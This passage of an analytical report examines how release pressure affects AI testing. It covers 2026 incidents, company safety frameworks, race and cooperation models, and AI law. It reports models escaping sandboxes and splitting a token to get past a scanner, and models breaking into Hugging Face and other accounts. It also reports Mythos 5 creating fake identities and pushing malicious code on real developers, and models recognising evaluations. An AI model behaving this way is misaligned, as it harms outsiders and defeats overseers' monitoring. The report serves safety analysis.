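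OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figures. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety work. Anthropic said in the same month that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

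The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. By then the company had confirmed that the model was at the critical level and had strengthened its protections against misuse. Outsiders have little basis for judging whether four weeks was enough.

On 20 September a different model got onto the internet during training, although OpenAI had meant to keep it offline. Monitors alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Staff were alerted far sooner than in July, when the models had been inside Hugging Face's systems for eight days before OpenAI noticed. But in August OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity behind its most serious alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes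 that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that class, staff took much too long to stop the run. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most powerful models while it added precautions.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of a task and telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up on a hard task, which would presumably have appealed to customers.

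This is the best evidence that launch dates do not always override testing. Testers found a problem in a model's behaviour, of a kind that had not stopped the flattering update in 2025, and the company called off the launch. But OpenAI probably lost less by waiting than it would have in a quieter month. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so its customers already had a new model. It was also under legal scrutiny. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face incident, and others had asked it to keep its documents. The release-date model implies that a company should test longer when it bears a larger share of the losses from a failure, as OpenAI now did. It also implies that the extra caution could fade if the scrutiny does.

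Anthropic's position is less clear because much of the evidence is a statement of intent. Axios, citing more than two dozen people, reported that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most powerful unreleased models were safe to release. Some feared that executives would put profit first. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports Anthropic's reply that it might slow down or hold back releases even when that was costly. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. That delay is firmer evidence than the statement, though its length and cost are not public. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

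OpenAI and Anthropic both have strong financial reasons not to slow down. Each filed papers for a stock-market listing in June 2026, and investors could value them in the trillions of dollars. In September the leaders of four AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, nevertheless agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Some sceptics suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic also had financial reasons for wanting to wait.

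### What the safety frameworks say about competitors

The leading companies acknowledge some of this pressure in their own safety rules. The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, four days after Semafor's summary of the Financial Times report. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must first confirm that the risks have changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's.

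*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, so this clause may change.

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training any model that reached a certain level of ability unless it could be sure the model would be safe. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge (Anthropic, 2026). One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

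GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that Anthropic now presents some of its strictest security measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place. Its promise to match a competitor's more effective safeguard, if Anthropic could introduce it at similar cost, works in the opposite direction from OpenAI's clause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

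The argument for such flexibility is reasonable. If a careless company has already released a dangerous model, a careful one that holds back a similar model loses customers and influence, while the public is hardly any safer. Anthropic argues that falling behind would itself be bad for safety.

Several companies can use the same argument in turn. If five companies each loosened their safeguards after a rival did, and each step raised the total risk by 5%, together they would raise it by 28%. Yet every company could say that its own step made no meaningful difference. OpenAI limits this by requiring itself to stay more protective than its rival, but that works only if somebody can reliably compare the two companies' safeguards.

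OpenAI's pause in August shows that a company can slow down for a few weeks without help from regulators, though the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can. The pause is weak evidence of whether one could do so for a year, during which rivals could win many of its customers.

These clauses cover the safeguards and conditions that a company sets for itself, and the published wording does not mention cutting evaluation time. They affect testing indirectly, because a company that can lower its requirements when a rival moves first has to demonstrate less before it releases a model, and so may need fewer tests.

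### Did short testing cause any of the incidents?

The evidence that testing times fell is fairly strong, at least for OpenAI. Evidence that short tests caused harm is much weaker.

| Case | Evidence of haste | Known harm | Would more testing time have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Company representative and anonymous staff | None traced to the short tests | Not applicable |
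| o3, 2025 | Anonymous accounts | None traced to the short tests | Not applicable |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | None in the company's statement | Flattery and bad advice for several days | Probably not, without a test for flattery |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Messages seen by reporters and anonymous accounts | Break-in at another company | Probably not, without monitoring |

The lack of known harm from GPT-4o and o3 is only slightly reassuring. If hurried evaluations missed a dangerous capability in one model out of ten, a company that released five models would still have a 59% chance of missing none. Harm from a missed capability could also stay unknown, because a criminal who used a model to plan an attack would be unlikely to report it.

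In the two cases where something went wrong, lack of time was not the main problem. The flattering update needed a different test and more attention to the testers who had doubts. At Hugging Face, the test itself caused the harm, which rarely happens with ordinary software. A longer evaluation under the same conditions would have given the models more time to do damage. OpenAI needed monitoring and a quicker response to alarms, and a deadline could have weakened both by making people reluctant to stop a test. The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue is the most obvious possible example, but OpenAI has not said whether the schedule influenced it.

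Its internal records could probably show whether release pressure contributed to the incident. It did if the staff on call that day discussed a launch date, or if managers turned down a request for more monitoring because it would take too long. If they thought the activity was harmless, the cause was closer to the mistaken assumptions behind the Ariane 5 and TSB failures. The published accounts don't include those discussions, and the two employees' emails cover only part of what happened.

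## Which lessons from software apply to AI assurance

### Rare failures at a billion conversations a day

The rule of three applies to AI models as well as to ordinary software. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of ten million. Testers would need about 30 million test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this even once. If the model then handled a billion conversations a day, it would give dangerous advice in about 100 of them.

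Such a service would get through 30 million conversations in 43 minutes, so a large company can afford to run that many. Checking them is harder, because a person who took a minute to read each one would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 person-years. A second AI model could do the reading, but if it raised a false alarm once in 1,000 conversations, people would have to find about three real failures among 30,000 false alarms. If it also missed half of the real failures, testers would need 60 million conversations.

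The calculation assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. Someone who wants dangerous advice will try one phrasing after another until something works, so they can find a failure that would otherwise be a one-in-ten-million accident. Testers can search the same way, which finds failures sooner but doesn't show how often ordinary users will run into them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of many test questions, then used the highest of these probabilities to predict the worst case among a much larger number of questions. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. Extrapolating by three orders of magnitude is more believable than extrapolating by the eleven that Butler and Finelli needed for a flight-control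 program. The forecasts still depend on testers asking the right kinds of question.

### Specifying and repairing a model

Proof and test coverage help less with AI models than with ordinary software, because nobody can write down everything a general-purpose model should do. A worried parent and a poisoner, for example, might use the same words to ask which cleaning products give off toxic gas. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* accepts that people can't turn all human values and intentions into explicit rules.

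Jackson's advice to concentrate on a few critical properties still works, because some of those properties belong to the ordinary software around the model. One clear requirement for a sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run a model, is that the model can't reach the internet. Engineers can review a sandbox and perhaps prove parts of it correct.

A sandbox has to withstand a persistent attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. Judging the sandbox by those models is similar to the mistake the Ariane 5 engineers made when they relied on a guidance unit's record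 on a slower rocket.

Repairing a model is also less precise than repairing a program. A programmer can correct a leap-year rule by changing one line. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, set during training, and developers usually can't find the few that cause a particular failure. They can train the model further, but this may change its behaviour elsewhere, as OpenAI's flattering update did. Under Littlewood's cautious rule for repaired programs, the retrained model counts as new, so the test of 30 million conversations has to start again. A filter that blocks certain answers is easier to repair because changing it doesn't change the model.

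A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but once the company publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy, remove its safeguards and keep it for good. Staged release offers no protection after that. Intel could replace its faulty Pentium chips, but a company can't trace and replace every downloaded copy of a model. Publishing the weights does let many more people test the model, so it would be sensible to offer it through the company's servers first and publish the weights later, if at all.

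### Tests that cause harm

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, learned that a realistic test can be dangerous. Over four days, it had seven models try to break into simulated company networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the models took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as it normally did at the time.

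In the worst run, Mythos 5 wrongly treated real software developers as targets. It created fake identities, offered one developer malicious code disguised as a bug fix, and used a second account to vouch for it. The developer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm and said it stopped the tests within about an hour of a security alert.

Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* reports that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face also involved four accounts on four other services, including one belonging to a customer of the computing firm Modal Labs.

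In the release-date models, the only costs of a day of testing are wages and lost income. Testing a capable AI model also brings some risk of harm to outsiders, so a longer test isn't always safer. The failures of Ariane 5, TSB and Starliner are all reasons to test with real parts under realistic conditions, but giving an AI model a live internet connection makes a test more dangerous as well as more realistic.

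### Models that recognise tests

Testing a model on a simulated internet is safer than using the real one, but the model may recognize that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a trial in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

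That figure doesn't show that the model's suspicion made it behave better. Anthropic has looked for such an effect by examining the model's internal workings. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape something the model did. For three earlier models the figure was 32–36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how the behaviour changed or by how much. AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in repeats of the July tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have realised they were in a test.

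If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a clean test result could be much weaker evidence. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test conversations, behaves perfectly whenever it does, and never suspects one in real use. Then only 1.2 million of the 30 million test conversations provide evidence about real use. If testers see no failures, they can claim only that the failure rate in real use is below one in 400,000, which would allow up to 2,500 failures a day in the billion-conversation service. This case is deliberately pessimistic, but testers can't say how pessimistic without knowing how suspicion changes behaviour.

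Ordinary software has also behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only while a test was running. Engineers had written that code on purpose, though, and investigators could look for it. Mythos 5 also made the reverse mistake of treating something real as part of a test. In AISI's July test, it reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, but still treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

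### When repair after release stops being safe

If tests are unrealistic, dangerous or easy for the model to recognise, real use becomes a more important source of evidence. This is the main argument for iterative deployment, in which a company releases gradually more capable models and improves its safeguards as problems appear. OpenAI argues that it learns from each model how to make the next one safe, and that society gets time to adapt.

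OpenAI gave a model to a limited number of staff, watched what it did, and found failures that its evaluations had missed. In one task, the model escaped its sandbox to post its results. In another, a scanner blocked it from using a password-like token, so it split the token in two to get past the scanner. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from these failures, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

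On 20 July 2026, the day before it announced the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored access. It didn't say how many sessions that covered. If there were 3,000, they would support only a claim that serious evasions occur in fewer than one in 1,000 sessions.

David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned that autumn and criticized iterative deployment in *The Atlantic*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes a passage in which he argued that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow in scale as models become more capable. People Matters reported that he wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with careful planning and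 several layers of protection. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, as it did that year.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had earlier complained that the company's published thinking favoured releasing a model unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The Challenger engineers faced much the same burden of proof the night before the launch.

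Nuclear power and aviation are awkward models for Robinson, because both industries learned a great deal from accidents. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him asking for "something much closer to perfection the first time", a standard that testing alone can't show has been met. But he is right about irreversible failures, because anything a company learns from one comes too late. If each of 12 launches had an independent 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 11%.

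Fixing ordinary software after release worked when failures were small, visible and reversible, and when the fix arrived in time. A chatbot's clumsy answer about a recipe meets all of these conditions. Flattery by a chatbot was hard to notice because users liked it. Helping someone make a biological weapon is a large failure, and it probably doesn't meet the other conditions either. A company can therefore reasonably use iterative deployment to improve a model's tone and still need strong evidence before release that the model won't help with weapons. Abilities that first appear in a new model are harder to handle because the company may not know whether their failures can safely be fixed after release.

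Layers of protection help much less if they tend to fail together, as Knight and Leveson's program versions did. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another, and the two may miss the same problems because they were trained on similar data. A monitor and a filter that each miss one bad action in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, but possibly as many as one in 100 if they were not.

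### A race that rewards taking risks

Companies might accept these lessons and still release too early because they fear losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the extreme case, in which the first team to build a very powerful AI system wins everything.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

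Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking gives that team about s − Δ, while losing gives it (1 − e)s, so it will overtake if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader's safety level can be no higher than Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead, the chance falls to 50% if enmity is 0.4, and the leader can be completely safe if enmity is 0.2 or below.

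The table applies the model with μ = 1 and averages over the possible capabilities. "Unknown" means that teams don't know even their own.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, all capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does knowing more about capabilities. Teams that know they are nearly level cut safety sharply, because a small cut can decide the race. The danger falls as μ increases, because skill then matters more than risk-taking.

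The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes a single winner, a single decision and teams that know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real companies make many releases, lose customers after embarrassing failures and often misjudge the risk, as Boeing did with MCAS. Some safety work also makes a product better. The model is more useful for showing which changes would help. Its result about information concerns only knowledge of rivals' capabilities. Knowing that a rival is keeping its safety promises could have the opposite effect, because a team would have less reason to fear losing the race by being cautious.

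### Calls to slow down together

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats safety as a collective action problem, in which companies would all do better if they were all careful, but each is tempted to cut corners. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do so, gains more when everyone cooperates, and loses less if it cooperates alone. Cooperation is also more likely if a company would gain little by cutting corners while others are careful, and if everyone would suffer when nobody cooperates.

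In 2026 companies had more reason to worry about the last of these. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he proposed that each company give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement including China. The evaluators were meant to build trust by checking whether companies kept their promises.

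Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development should slow, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Amodei also wanted an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, while Altman thought companies could start without one. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. That may be true of harm to a company's own customers, but it is less convincing about harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

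President Trump rejected an AI slowdown within days of CEOs calling for one, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Releases didn't slow much. NDTV cites a count of 16 models launched by ten Chinese companies in September, and its own count for the large American companies is at least 10 to 12 models and variants.

Competition from China is the most serious objection to slowing. Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In November he proposed that American law should bar a company from using a powerful new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. If a company trained two generations a year and each 90-day wait delayed the next generation by 90 days, it would lose six months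 a year and could use up a six-month lead within 12 months. The actual loss would be smaller because other research would continue.

Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and guarding against theft, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). In the race model, a larger lead allows more safety, but export controls may also increase enmity. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described his plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out. If controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader would choose the same safety level as before, 0.4.

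Others think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). A ban would face the same difficulty with China, and someone would have to define which AI is too powerful to control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls even a pause infeasible and undesirable.

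### Remedies from older industries

A guaranteed testing period would protect testers' time when earlier work overruns. Each company would also lose less by waiting if its rivals had to wait too. However, the rule has to specify a length. In the running example of a program with 1,250 faults, a maker that bears a fifth of the cost of failures releases on day 80. The best date for everyone is day 161, but a 90-day minimum would delay release by only ten days. For an AI model, nobody knows the best date, and extra time helps little if the tests are the wrong ones. Amodei's 60-to-90-day period would delay a model's use in research, not its release. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work.

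Independent assessors could notice that the tests are wrong if they have enough access. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Four teams are a small sample, but the result supports Amodei's demand for employee-like access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi doubts that evaluators are getting all of that access, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

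Assessors also need the power to delay a release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, doesn't give them that power. It commits each company to an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports. But it is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or method of testing. A company that chooses its own auditor has reason to prefer a lenient one, as did the vendors Anderson described under the Common Criteria. Amodei's November proposal is stronger because the government could block a model that independent testers found unsafe. The FAA had that power over Boeing and still missed the fault in MCAS, so assessors would also have to learn about late changes.

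A safety case, like Jackson's dependability case, requires the company to show from evidence that its system is safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that an AI company could make: the model is unable to cause a disaster, controls around it would prevent one, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first is the easiest to test, but it fails once a model is capable enough to cause a disaster. OpenAI could not use it for hacking after confirming that GPT-6 Astra was at the critical level. The second relies on monitors, and AISI reports that models are becoming harder to monitor. The third relies on tests that models may recognise as tests, and the fourth requires the company to show that the advisers are trustworthy.

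A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the Nimrod's safety case full of errors and blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An AI safety case would need a critic whose job is to find flaws in its argument.

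Companies can be held liable even without agreement on testing methods. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes the slowdown and points to the civil and criminal liability companies already face. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with new safety rules, but he thinks liability isn't enough without regulation.

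The size of the possible losses supports his argument. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Reporter.gr said before Anthropic's stock-market listing that the company might be worth $2 trillion, which on paper would cover such a loss. But much of that value would probably vanish after the disaster, and no company could pay for a pandemic. The EU's new Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals, so a business in Hugging Face's position couldn't claim under it.

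### What the law requires

Three laws directly regulate the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

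| Law | In force | Main duties before or at release | Reporting of serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a summary of risk assessments and of any outside testing | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
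| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce serious risks; protect it from theft | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the three laws sets a minimum testing time or requires a company to get permission before release. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law leaves it out. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which is the strongest power of the three, but either step would come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

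SB 53 covers one risk that release rules miss, because it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was one that OpenAI never meant to release. But the developer writes both the framework and the assessment. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which thezvi sees as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another for its real decisions. A fine of $1 million is also small compared with the cost of delay, since a company that earned $10 billion a year from its models would take in that much every 53 minutes.
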